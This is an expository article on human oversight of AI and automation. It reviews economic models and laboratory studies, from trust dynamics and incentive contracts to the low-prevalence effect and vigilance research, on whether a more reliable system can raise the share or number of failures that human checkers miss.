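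The argument assumes that the old level of checking works as well after the upgrade as it did before. It would fail if the upgrade introduced new errors that were harder to find or more damaging. Otherwise, the upgrade can cause a net loss only if the overseer believes something false, the losses fall on somebody else, or the overseer faces a limit they do not control.

#### Wrong beliefs

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who has a fixed amount of time to divide among projects. She spends t₀ setting up each one, the AI attempts it, and she then reviews the result for a time t. The AI fails with probability q, and her review corrects a failure with probability 1 − exp(−t). With C units of working time, the number of projects that succeed is

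C × (1 − q × exp(−t)) / (t + t₀)

A longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If the worker knows q, a better AI always increases the number of successes. She stops reviewing when q falls to 1/(1 + t₀).

In their model, the AI's failure rate is exp(−αs), where s is the AI's scale, measured as the logarithm of its size or computing power, and α is how effectively scale improves its performance on the task. The worker knows the scale but may overestimate α. If the true failure rate is q and she believes α is twice its true value, she believes the failure rate is q². She thinks an AI that fails half the time fails a quarter of the time, and an AI that fails one time in ten fails one time in a hundred. She therefore underestimates the failure rate by a larger factor with every upgrade, so her overtrust grows, as a reversal requires.

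The table works out their formulas for 100 units of working time, with t₀ = 1.

| AI's failure rate | Rate the overtrusting worker believes | Successes, calibrated worker | Successes, overtrusting worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no help) | 100% | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 80% | 64% | 35.6 | 33.8 |
| 71% | 50% | 38.2 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 25% | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When the failure rate falls from 80 to 71 per cent, the overtrusting worker stops reviewing and completes fewer projects successfully than she would without the AI. At 50 per cent she does as well as the calibrated worker, because reviewing is no longer worthwhile. The failure rates in this example are very high, but the loss occurs at lower rates when set-up takes longer. If t₀ is 9, her output is below the unaided level when the AI fails 32 per cent of the time.

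Qi and Wang prove that output must fall over some range if the overestimate is large enough. Underestimates only slow the gains. Qi and Wang do not measure how much real workers overestimate α, or whether the error takes this form, but they give reasons why it might persist: people use the same AI for very different tasks, new versions arrive before they have learned how good the last one was, and they may never find out whether advice they ignored was right. If workers corrected their beliefs after a few bad results, the loss would be temporary.

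#### Costs that fall on others

An overseer who bears only part of the loss from a failure will stop checking too early. Suppose a human analyst faces the same choice as the AI reviewer, between a 27-minute check that catches everything and no check at all. If an error loses 600 minutes, split equally between her and her client, she checks only when more than 9 per cent of drafts are wrong. An upgrade that cuts the error rate from 10 to 8 per cent therefore makes her stop checking. Her expected loss falls from 27 minutes per draft to 24, while her client's rises from zero to 24. Together they lose 21 more minutes per draft than before the upgrade, although nobody has a wrong belief.

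An employer can try to solve this with pay. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. To see how it arises, suppose an employer cannot observe whether a worker checks a result, so he pays a bonus B whenever the final result is correct. Checking costs the worker effort worth e and catches a share d of the AI's failures. It only affects her bonus when the AI has failed, so on average it earns her B × q × d. She will check only if

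B ≥ e/(q × d)

If the failure rate falls tenfold, the bonus has to rise tenfold. The employer also pays it mostly for results that the AI got right without the overseer's help.

The next table uses invented figures. Checking takes ten cents' worth of effort and catches 90 per cent of failures, and each uncaught failure costs the employer $50. The last column assumes he chooses the cheaper option.

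| Failure rate | Bonus needed | Cost per task with checking | Cost per task without checking | Escaped failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.11 | $1.60 | $5.00 | 1% |
| 5% | $2.22 | $2.46 | $2.50 | 0.5% |
| 4% | $2.78 | $2.97 | $2.00 | 4% |
| 1% | $11.11 | $11.15 | $0.50 | 1% |

Cutting the AI's failure rate from 10 to 5 per cent halves the escaped failures but costs the employer more, because he has to pay so much for vigilance. At 4 per cent he gives up on checking, and escaped failures rise eightfold. He would prefer the 10 per cent version to either of these. Knowledge at Wharton says rational leaders may prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, and a model by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua also allows for this. At 1 per cent the AI is good enough to use alone, and the employer is better off than he was at the start.

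Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the result to other ways of paying for accuracy. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, and workers care only about their average pay, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/q. They also show that payments grow without limit under any rule based solely on whether results are correct, but the minimum they prove for such rules in general is only logarithmic, which rises far more slowly than 1/q. An employer can avoid this problem by paying for something else, such as catching seeded failures.

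It also helps if the worker can tell where failures are likely. Suppose the AI fails on 1 per cent of tasks overall, but all the failures occur in one tenth of the tasks, which she can recognise in advance. The failure rate within that tenth is 10 per cent, so a bonus of $1.11 on those tasks is enough. Bastani and Cachon's work supports choosing AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses over AI that is uniformly reliable.

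All of this assumes that people check only if they are paid to. A pharmacist may check because she cares about her patients or could lose her licence. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the contracting argument assumes this without testing it.

A worker's mistaken belief about the AI can also benefit the firm when the two share costs. In Qi and Wang's model, the firm pays for each use of the AI and the worker ignores that expense, so she takes on more projects and reviews each one less than the firm would like. If she slightly underestimates the AI, she reviews for longer, which can raise the firm's profit. In that case, training her to judge the AI accurately would lower profit.

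#### Limits the overseer does not control

An overseer may also be unable to keep checking as much as before. In Lijo's example, an analyst spends 12.3 minutes checking each draft when the AI fails 10 per cent of the time. An upgrade halves the failure rate, and her manager then allows her only two minutes per draft. Even if she knows the exact failure rate and cares about every error, she can't check for longer. She now lets through errors in 3.4 per cent of drafts instead of 0.85 per cent, and the combined loss from checking time and missed errors rises from 18.3 to 22.3 minutes per draft.

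Other limits come from how people combine evidence. Suppose a doctor reads a scan and an AI trained on the same textbooks agrees with her. She may take this as independent confirmation, although both are relying on the same shadow on the scan. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), a worker makes a yes-or-no decision by adding up her own evidence and the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. Ignoring this overlap, a mistake known as correlation neglect, makes her count the shared evidence twice. Kong and colleagues treat this mistake as a wrong belief about the overlap, but it may be hard to correct if she cannot see the basis for the AI's answer.

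A worker who neglects the overlap completely decides by the sign of

ℓ_H + β × ℓ_A

where ℓ_H and ℓ_A measure how strongly her own evidence and the AI's favour "yes", and β is the weight she gives the AI. Let τ_H and τ_A measure how informative each source is. The AI makes her less accurate than she would be alone if λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and

τ_A < τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2)/β

So the AI has to be both redundant and weak. Within this range, improving it can make her decisions worse, because she gives more weight to evidence she has already counted.

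The effect is small in a typical case. Suppose the worker alone is right 76.0 per cent of the time, gives the AI full weight (β = 1), and already has nine tenths of its evidence. Their joint accuracy is 75.4 per cent if the AI is right 59 per cent of the time, and falls to 75.1 per cent if the AI is right 65 per cent of the time. The AI has to be right about 74 per cent of the time before she does as well with it as without it. Trusting the AI more could reduce her accuracy further, and giving it less weight would protect her.

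Kong and colleagues also fitted their model to data from ChatBench, a study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's answer. The 315 workers in their sample were right 61 per cent of the time alone and 82 per cent of the time with help. The workers gave the AI only about 0.29 of the weight they should have, and the data were inconsistent with their ignoring the overlap completely. At that weight, the AI could have made them less accurate only if the overlap had been above 0.86, but Kong and colleagues estimated it at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o alone was right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the workers who used it, so those workers would have done better to rely on it more.

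## Predicting how trust, attention and skill respond

A calculation of how much checking is worthwhile assumes that the overseer knows roughly how often the system fails and can carry out the checks she chooses. In practice she has to estimate the failure rate from experience, recognise failures, concentrate for a whole shift and sometimes take over from the system. Psychologists have separate theories about each of these tasks. Most of the theories, taken alone, predict that a more reliable system still reduces harm, though harm falls proportionally less than the failure rate.

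### Trust

The best-known model of how trust in automation changes comes from experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray ran in the early 1990s. People operated a simulated pasteurisation plant, by hand or with three automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) found that the effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. A model based on the operators' trust, confidence in their own manual control and individual biases explained 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in how much they used the controllers. The operators also monitored controllers more often if they distrusted them, which links trust to the miss rate.

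Lee and See describe the change in trust as a first-order process. In its simplest form,

T(n+1) = T(n) + a × (P(n) − T(n))

where T(n) is trust at task n, P(n) is how well the automation performs on that task, and a is a fraction between 0 and 1. A failure lowers trust, and good performance then restores it along an exponential curve. The smaller a is, the longer recovery takes.

As failures get rarer, trust has more time to recover between them. Suppose trust recovers with a time constant of 20 tasks, so that about two thirds of the lost trust returns within 20 tasks. If the system fails on 5 per cent of tasks, there is a 64 per cent chance that it will fail again in that time, while the overseer is still wary. If it fails on 0.1 per cent, the chance is 2 per cent. If she misses 10 per cent of failures when she is most wary and 50 per cent when her trust has fully recovered, her overall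 miss rate is about 30 per cent at a failure rate of 5 per cent, 46 per cent at 0.5 per cent and 49 per cent at 0.1 per cent. The average elasticity is 0.19 between failure rates of 5 and 0.5 per cent, and 0.04 between 0.5 and 0.1 per cent. If every failure fully restores her wariness, which then fades exponentially, the elasticity stays below 1 whatever figures we choose.

#### Why experience does not calibrate belief

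Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two properties of trust that affect how well it matches what a system can do. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. *Specificity* is how closely trust follows a particular function of the system, or its capability at a particular moment. A pharmacist whose trust lacks specificity might see a program handle a thousand adult doses correctly and then trust it with newborns' doses too.

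Poor resolution, meaning difficulty telling levels of reliability apart, can protect the benefit of an upgrade. If an overseer can't tell a system that fails once in 100 tasks from one that fails once in 1,000, they have no reason to check the better one less.

When a system rarely fails, its users find it almost impossible to learn from experience how much to trust it. If it fails on 0.1 per cent of tasks, about 61 per cent of users will have seen no failure after 500 tasks. Another 30 per cent will have seen one, which suggests a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, and the remaining 9 per cent will have seen more, so no user's own record gives the true rate. If an upgrade then cuts the rate to 0.01 per cent, 95 per cent of users will see no failure in their next 500 tasks, and most of them could not detect the improvement. A pharmacist handles 500 prescriptions in a day, but a doctor who consults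 a diagnostic program five times a day needs 100 working days to handle as many cases.

People therefore have to base much of their trust on other things. Lee and See mention reputation and gossip, and cite an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings until gossip suggested that false alarms were rarer than they were. They also report that people trust and rely on automation less if it was unreliable at first, even after it improves. A pharmacist who remembers the old program may keep checking the new one, while a colleague hired after the upgrade does not. The miss rate would then rise over years, as the staff who remember the old program leave.

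Frequent feedback may not be enough to make trust follow reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) asked 80 people to judge whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, with advice from an automated assistant. Over 300 trials, the assistant's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Participants learned the right answer after every trial, but their trust did not follow the changes in reliability. Those who began with the reliable assistant trusted it more throughout. This fits poorly with the changing trust that Lee measured, but the tasks were very different. Holland and Neyedli's images were split 51 to 49 between the two colours, so participants could hardly check the advice for themselves.

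#### When trust feeds on itself

An overseer may never hear about the failures she misses. If a system fails on 0.1 per cent of tasks and she misses half of its failures, she has a 78 per cent chance of noticing none in 500 tasks. Lee and See point out that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even if the automation occasionally fails.

This loop can produce a reversal. Take the analyst in Lijo's model, whose best miss rate is q†/q̂, where q̂ is the failure rate she believes in and q† is the rate below which checking is not worthwhile. Suppose she estimates q̂ only from the errors she catches, so that q̂ = q × (1 − m). Her miss rate then settles where

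m × (1 − m) = q†/q

The left side cannot exceed a quarter, so there is no such point if q is below 4 × q†, or 3.4 per cent with Lijo's figures. At a failure rate of 4 per cent, she ends up missing 30 per cent of errors, and 1.2 per cent of drafts go out wrong. At 3 per cent, each cut in checking hides more errors from her, which seems to justify another cut, until she checks nothing and 3 per cent of drafts go out wrong. The combined loss from checking and errors is 13.5 minutes per draft at the 4 per cent failure rate and 18 minutes at 3 per cent. This is only a calculation, and a few complaints from clients could stop her from cutting further, but it suggests that telling overseers about the failures they missed matters most when the system is good.

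If trust is changing, people should check more after a visible failure and then gradually check less. *Looks Fine to Me* found a similar pattern among people overseeing AI agents. Managers can also ask overseers how often they think the system fails and compare the answers with pooled records, which contain far more failures than any one person sees.

### Detection

Even an overseer who knows the true failure rate and examines every output may miss a larger share of failures as they get rarer. Signal detection theory explains why. Wrong outputs look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The overseer therefore needs a *criterion*, a level of suspicion above which she objects. With a stricter (higher) criterion, she raises fewer false alarms but misses more wrong outputs. Her *sensitivity*, d′, is the difference between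 how suspicious wrong and correct outputs look on average, in standard deviations.

If suspicion follows a normal distribution in each group, with the same spread, the criterion that minimises the total cost of mistakes is

k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − q)/(q × C)]

k is the distance above the average for correct outputs, and C is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. The miss rate is Φ(k − d′), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As q falls, k rises, because a slightly odd output from a system that is nearly always right is probably right.

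The table gives the results for an overseer with a d′ of 2.

| Cost of a miss | Failure rate | Miss rate | Misses per 10,000 tasks | False alarms per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 10% | 54% | 539 | 161 |
| Same as a false alarm | 1% | 90% | 90 | 5 |
| 100 times a false alarm | 10% | 1.4% | 14 | 5,227 |
| 100 times a false alarm | 1% | 16% | 16 | 1,583 |

When costs are equal, a tenfold fall in the failure rate cuts misses sixfold. The average elasticity is 0.22, so the hospital or firm gets most of the reduction in harm it might have hoped for.

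But if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the elasticity is 1.06 and slightly more failures get through after the upgrade. The overseer has not made a mistake, since the total harm from misses and false alarms still falls by about half. When failures are rare, the elasticity exceeds 1 if she misses fewer than about 6 per cent of them at a d′ of 2, or fewer than about 0.35 per cent at a d′ of 3. A reversal by this route therefore requires a very careful overseer who finds failures hard to recognise and accepts many false alarms before the upgrade. In the table, she questions more than half of the correct outputs.

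#### The low-prevalence effect

People who search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour on an X-ray, miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent of targets when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. The average elasticity of the miss rate with respect to target rarity was therefore 0.37. Missed targets fell from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent of all images, about a twelvefold drop. With a constant miss rate, they would have fallen fiftyfold.

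*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but there was no reliable effect on their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Novices and professionals did not reliably differ. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest effects. Few of the studies used targets rarer than 1 per cent, the range in which many reliable systems operate.

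Data from a smartphone game cover lower frequencies. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs of Duke University analysed about 200 million trials of Airport Scanner, whose players look for 78 kinds of forbidden item in X-rays of luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The miss rate therefore rose about ninefold while frequency fell at least 6.7-fold, so the average elasticity was at most about 1.2. A reversal is possible but not demonstrated, since the rare items were different objects and may have been harder to spot. Mitroff and Biggs reported in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* that detection fell with the logarithm of frequency. This means each tenfold fall in frequency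 adds the same number of percentage points to the miss rate, so the relative rise is largest for items that people seldom miss.

The frequency of each type of failure may also matter. If a dosing program makes ten kinds of error, the pharmacist may be good at catching the common ones but poor at catching the rare ones, even if the program fails quite often overall.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. Most overseers do not get such prompt feedback, so the shift may be smaller at work than in laboratory studies. In some experiments without feedback, including one on spotting road hazards, the shift disappeared. In simpler classification tasks it reversed, and people counted milder cases as targets. A pharmacist who did this would query more correct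 doses as the program improved.

#### Stopping too early

The criterion is only part of the explanation. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that when targets are rare, people also decide faster that none is present. They proposed a separate quitting threshold, which determines how long someone searches before giving up.

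An overseer with a stricter criterion for flagging errors sees the suspicious dose and lets it pass, while one with a lower quitting threshold stops checking before reaching it. Both changes raise the miss rate, but a stricter criterion should also reduce false alarms, and a lower quitting threshold should reduce checking time. If misses rise while false alarms and checking time stay level, the remaining failures have probably become harder to recognise.

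A remedy may work without changing either threshold. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed in searches that contained a known target and gave feedback afterwards, much like seeded failures. People then missed fewer rare targets, but eye tracking showed that they neither inspected more items nor changed their criterion. Their eyes went to items that resembled the inserted targets, and the benefit depended on how often the matching target had appeared. Seeding one kind of wrong dose might therefore do little to help people catch other kinds.

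### Attention

Signal detection theory in this form assumes that the overseer looks at every output. Vigilance research studies how well people keep looking. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments mostly use brief signals, whereas a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. A safety driver who looks away for three seconds may miss the whole failure, but a pharmacist can return to the prescription, so lapses should affect her miss rate less.

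*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews evidence that people become worse at distinguishing rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. In the early vigilance experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite, the rarity of signals changed only people's criterion, which is how readily they report a signal. A reliability gain should therefore worsen the decrement mainly if the organisation responds with longer shifts or the work becomes more monotonous.

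Overseeing a system will probably become more monotonous as the system gets more reliable, but only up to a point. If an overseer watches 60 tasks an hour, a 10 per cent failure rate produces six failures an hour, a 1 per cent rate produces one every 100 minutes, and a 0.1 per cent rate produces one every 17 hours. Going from 10 to 1 per cent therefore reduces the failures in an average half-hour from three to usually none. A further cut to 0.1 per cent makes little difference to that half-hour, so the elasticity from boredom alone should approach zero when failures are very rare.

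People's minds also wander from the task. In studies that Gouraud and colleagues cite, this took up between 24 and 60 per cent of people's time. It happens more in easy, familiar and monotonous tasks. In one flight-simulator study, pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system, and they thought about unrelated matters when they could have been planning the rest of the flight. That study varied the degree of automation, so it does not show what happens when the same autopilot fails less often.

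#### Looking elsewhere by choice

An overseer can also miss a failure because she has chosen to do something else, which may be sensible if the system is reliable. Gouraud and colleagues describe the experiment that first demonstrated complacency, in which people detected far fewer automation failures when they had two other tasks than when monitoring was their only job. If they had been unable to keep watching, they should have done badly in both conditions.

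The distinction can be hard to draw from misses alone, because mind wandering can itself be deliberate or accidental. Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether complacency leads to mind wandering or the other way round. Three observations help to separate choice from inability:

- An overseer who chooses to look elsewhere should catch more failures when her manager removes the competing work or raises the stakes. Bainbridge's point about vigilance was that even highly motivated people cannot keep it up.
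- Her other work should improve as her monitoring gets worse. A wandering mind helps with neither task.
- An eye tracker should show her looking at something else. If she misses failures while looking straight at the display, and misses more of them late in a shift, she probably cannot keep watching well enough.

Better pay for catching failures may change how closely an overseer chooses to monitor, but an overseer who has spent two hours watching a screen where little happens needs a break.

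If she divides her attention sensibly, the elasticity may be close to 1, as in the basic model of optimal checking. Very small returns are therefore more likely to come from her choosing to look elsewhere than from the vigilance decrement.

### Skill and situation awareness

To prevent harm, an overseer must be able to respond to a failure as well as notice it. The three levels of *situation awareness* are perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. An operator of an automated system who loses one or more of these has the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Gouraud and colleagues write that such an operator may take longer to detect a failure, decide whether to intervene and find the right action, or may be unable to do so.

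One lapse in attention can make the next more likely. In a model that Gouraud and colleagues describe, a lapse leaves a person with a poorer understanding of the situation, so events then make less sense to her and hold her attention less well.

The out-of-the-loop problem makes failures more harmful as well as easier to miss. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and it drifted off course for 24 hours. An overseer who noticed after 20 hours might still have prevented the grounding, but with less room to correct the course. Suppose a tenfold fall in the failure rate doubles both the miss rate and the average harm from each escaped failure (an elasticity of 0.3 in each case). Total harm then falls to 40 per cent of its old level, rather than the 20 per cent that someone counting only escaped failures would expect.

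These effects have different time scales. An operator can lose track of a process within minutes and, judging by the plants Bainbridge described, recover a picture of it within half an hour. Manual skill fades over months. At 500 tasks a day, an overseer who catches every failure gets five chances a day to practise if the failure rate is 1 per cent, but only one every 20 working days if it is 0.01 per cent. A month-long trial might find that an upgrade works well, because the staff still have the skills they learned on the old version.

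Fading skill may also increase reliance. Lee and See report that operators with low confidence in their own abilities were more inclined to leave control to the automation. If people notice that their skills are fading, they may hesitate to overrule a system even when they suspect it is wrong.

Much of the evidence on this problem, like much of Bainbridge's, concerns how much of a task is automated. It does not measure how much worse people respond to failures when a system that already does the whole task starts to fail less often, so any elasticity for this mechanism is a guess.

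The size of the problem should also depend on the overseer's job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between taking over when an AI system fails and detecting errors in its output. Taking over safely requires situation awareness. A safety driver must have it within a second or two, whereas a pharmacist who spots a wrong dose can usually look up the right one.

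A trainer can test for the out-of-the-loop problem by announcing a failure, so that the overseer doesn't have to notice it herself, and watching what she does. If she responds late or does the wrong thing, better alarms will not be enough. If she does well after a short briefing on the current situation, she had lost awareness of it. If the briefing doesn't help, she has probably lost skill.

### Comparing the mechanisms

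Several of these mechanisms can raise the miss rate at the same time, so the size of the rise is not enough to identify the cause. The table lists signs that can help distinguish them. Entries marked "Inferred" follow from a model or an argument, and the experiments described here did not measure them directly.

| Mechanism | Time scale | Expected elasticity of the miss rate | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|---|
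| Trust | Several trials after a fault; years if it depends on staff turnover (inferred) | Below 1 if wariness simply fades after each failure; above 1 if overseers learn only of failures they catch (both inferred) | Checking rises after a visible failure and then fades |
| Stricter criterion | Within a session if feedback is immediate (inferred) | 0.22 in the equal-cost example (inferred); 0.37 in one search experiment, which may include quitting sooner; above 1 for very careful overseers (inferred) | False alarms fall as misses rise |
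| Choice to look elsewhere | As soon as other work competes (inferred) | Up to about 1 (inferred) | Misses fall when the other work is removed or the stakes rise (second part inferred) |
| Inability to keep watching | About half an hour on watch | Near 0 once failures are very rare (inferred) | Misses rise during a shift, even with eyes on the display (second part inferred) |
| Loss of situation awareness | Minutes to hours (inferred) | Unknown; severity also rises (inferred) | Poor response to an announced failure, which a briefing corrects (inferred) |
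| Loss of skill | Months (inferred) | Unknown; severity also rises (inferred) | Poor response to an announced failure, even after a briefing (inferred) |

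## Evidence from laboratory monitoring tasks

Theories of trust and attention predict that people miss a larger share of failures as automation improves, but they leave the size of the increase uncertain. In a laboratory, researchers can set the failure rate and count how many failures people catch. They have run such experiments since the early 1990s, many on simplified flight simulators. People often monitor reliable automation badly in these experiments, but results conflict on whether they monitor it worse than they monitor less reliable automation. None of the experiments described here shows a reversal caused by a lower failure rate alone.

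### Constant and variable reliability

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three tasks on one screen. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions each moved a gauge's pointer away from its normal position. When the automation detected a malfunction, it turned on a red light and fixed the problem in four seconds. When it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

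For one group, the automation's reliability was constant. The automation detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) in every block for half of these participants, and 9 of the 16 (56.25 per cent) for the other half. For another group, reliability alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

The two groups caught similar shares of the automation's failures in the first block, but the group with variable reliability did significantly better in every later block. It caught more than 80 per cent of failures after the fourth block, while detection stayed low in the group with constant reliability. In a 1993 article, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. They also found that when monitoring was people's only task, they caught failures very efficiently and variations in reliability made no difference.

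Parasuraman and his co-authors had predicted the advantage of variable reliability, based on an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. She argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that similar encounters reinforce that view. Automation that behaves the same way in every block gives them no reason to revise it. The researchers were more surprised that the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose automation failed seven times in ten minutes did not monitor it detectably better than people whose automation failed twice.

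For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off but kept the malfunctions, so participants now had 16 to deal with in every block. The constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

Two features of the design probably made monitoring worse. The experimenters told participants to watch for failures but to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated. Participants may have neglected the gauges partly because they were following these instructions. Undetected malfunctions also corrected themselves after ten seconds, so participants saw little sign of what they had missed.

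### Higher levels of reliability

Other researchers did find that the level of reliability matters. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment by May and colleagues in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though they still did worse than people working by hand. Singh, Tiwari and Singh trained 120 non-pilots for 30 or 60 minutes on a flight simulation and found more complacency when reliability was high and constant.

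Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested reliability levels closer to those of real equipment. In two studies, participants performed a manual flight task while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays for failures. The more reliable the displays were, the more participants trusted them and the less well they monitored them. At realistic levels of reliability, their monitoring was severely impaired. Monitoring was also worse for displays that demanded more thought. These findings support diminishing returns from added reliability, but worse monitoring alone does not show that more reliable automation makes overall performance worse.

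Bailey and Scerbo also found that monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, reports that this decline continued for highly reliable systems in particular. Short experiments may therefore underestimate the elasticity. Suppose people initially miss 20 per cent of one system's failures and 30 per cent of a second system's, which fails a tenth as often. If after several sessions they still miss 20 per cent with the first system but 60 per cent with the second, the elasticity has risen from 0.18 to 0.48.

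### Monitoring several systems at once

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people monitor three automated displays with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 per cent. Participants caught a similar share of failures at each level, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention roughly equally among the displays. The researchers call this *system-wide trust*, meaning people trust a set of automated displays as a whole instead of judging each one separately.

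The result shows how people divide their attention among displays. It doesn't show how closely they would monitor if all three displays improved, so it doesn't establish that a reliability gain brings its full benefit, even though it seems to suggest this. System-wide trust could also make an upgrade to one system harmful elsewhere. Suppose a pharmacist uses one program to propose doses and another to warn of dangerous drug interactions. If the dosing program improves and she relaxes about both, she may miss more interactions, even though the interaction program fails as often as before. The hospital would not detect this harm if it counted only wrong doses.

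The type of failure mattered more than how reliable the automation was. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. They also caught fewer failures when their workload was high.

An upgrade that removes false alarms can make people more willing to respond to alarms, which usually reduces harm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) explains that people rely less on an alarm's silence if the alarm often misses danger. Removing misses should therefore make them more willing to assume that silence means safety, which can reduce the benefit of the upgrade. A single figure such as "95 per cent reliable" does not distinguish false alarms from misses.

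### Near-perfect automation

In most of these experiments the automation fails so often that participants expect the next failure. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) made failures much rarer in *Near-Perfect Automation*. For 40 minutes, 73 people monitored three search feeds in which the automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. The miss was caught by 34 per cent and the false alarm by 67 per cent. The figure for the miss is rough because there were only 73 participants and each had one chance to catch it, so the true rate could plausibly be between 23 and 45 per cent.

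Trust rose among participants who did not notice the failures and fell among those who did. This is good evidence for one part of the loop in which overseers learn only of the failures they catch. The experiment was too short to show whether the extra trust then caused participants to miss more failures.

Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied whether people notice when automation gets worse without warning. Their data came from 60 people who used a decision aid that was initially 75 or 90 per cent reliable and then lost 0, 5 or 10 per cent of its reliability. When the loss was small, people were less likely to report a problem if the aid had started at 90 per cent than if it had started at 75.

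This is surprising because a 5 per cent loss raises the failure rate by about half for an aid that starts at 90 per cent, but by only about a fifth for one that starts at 75 per cent. But making fewer reports was partly a good thing, because a report was a false alarm if the aid had lost no reliability. Reports also rose more steeply with the size of the loss when the aid had started at 90 per cent. People with a reliable aid may therefore overlook small losses but still notice large ones.

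### Diminishing returns or a reversal?

More failures go undetected after an upgrade only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. The table compares that requirement with the results of the two experiments that allow a comparison. The researchers did not report the values in the third and fourth columns, which are calculated from the reliability levels.

| Experiment | Change in reliability | Rise in miss rate needed for a reversal | Fall in escaped failures if the miss rate stays constant | Observed difference in detection |
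|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | 56.25% to 87.5% | More than 3.5-fold | 71% | Not significant |
| Foroughi and colleagues | 70% to 85% | More than 2-fold | 50% | Mostly none |
| Foroughi and colleagues | 85% to 95% | More than 3-fold | 67% | Mostly none |

Taken at face value, both experiments imply an elasticity of about zero. The 1992 result is weak evidence for this because the experiment was small and could easily have missed a difference. If the 24 participants were split evenly, only six worked at each constant level.

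But the 1992 experiment makes a reversal unlikely over that range. The 87.5 per cent version failed two sevenths as often as the 56.25 per cent version, so more of its failures could go undetected only if people missed fewer than 29 per cent of the less reliable version's failures. The constant group's low detection rate makes that unlikely. If people missed half of the less reliable version's failures, the elasticity was at most 0.55, even if they missed every failure of the more reliable one.

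A reversal looks more plausible if an upgrade also makes automation more consistent. Suppose a plant replaces automation that alternates between 56.25 and 87.5 per cent reliability with a version that always achieves 87.5 per cent. Failures fall from an average of 4.5 per block to 2. If operators missed 20 per cent of the old version's failures, 0.9 per block went unnoticed. They would miss more than that with the new version if they overlooked over 45 per cent of its failures, and participants with constant reliability may well have missed that many. The operators would then do worse at least partly because the automation had become more consistent, not just because it failed less often.

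The near-perfect condition can't be compared with a less reliable version, but its results indicate how well people would have to monitor one. Participants failed to catch the automation's miss 66 per cent of the time. A version that failed ten times as often would let fewer failures through only if people missed less than 6.6 per cent of them. Even the variable group in 1992, which did comparatively well, probably missed more than that.

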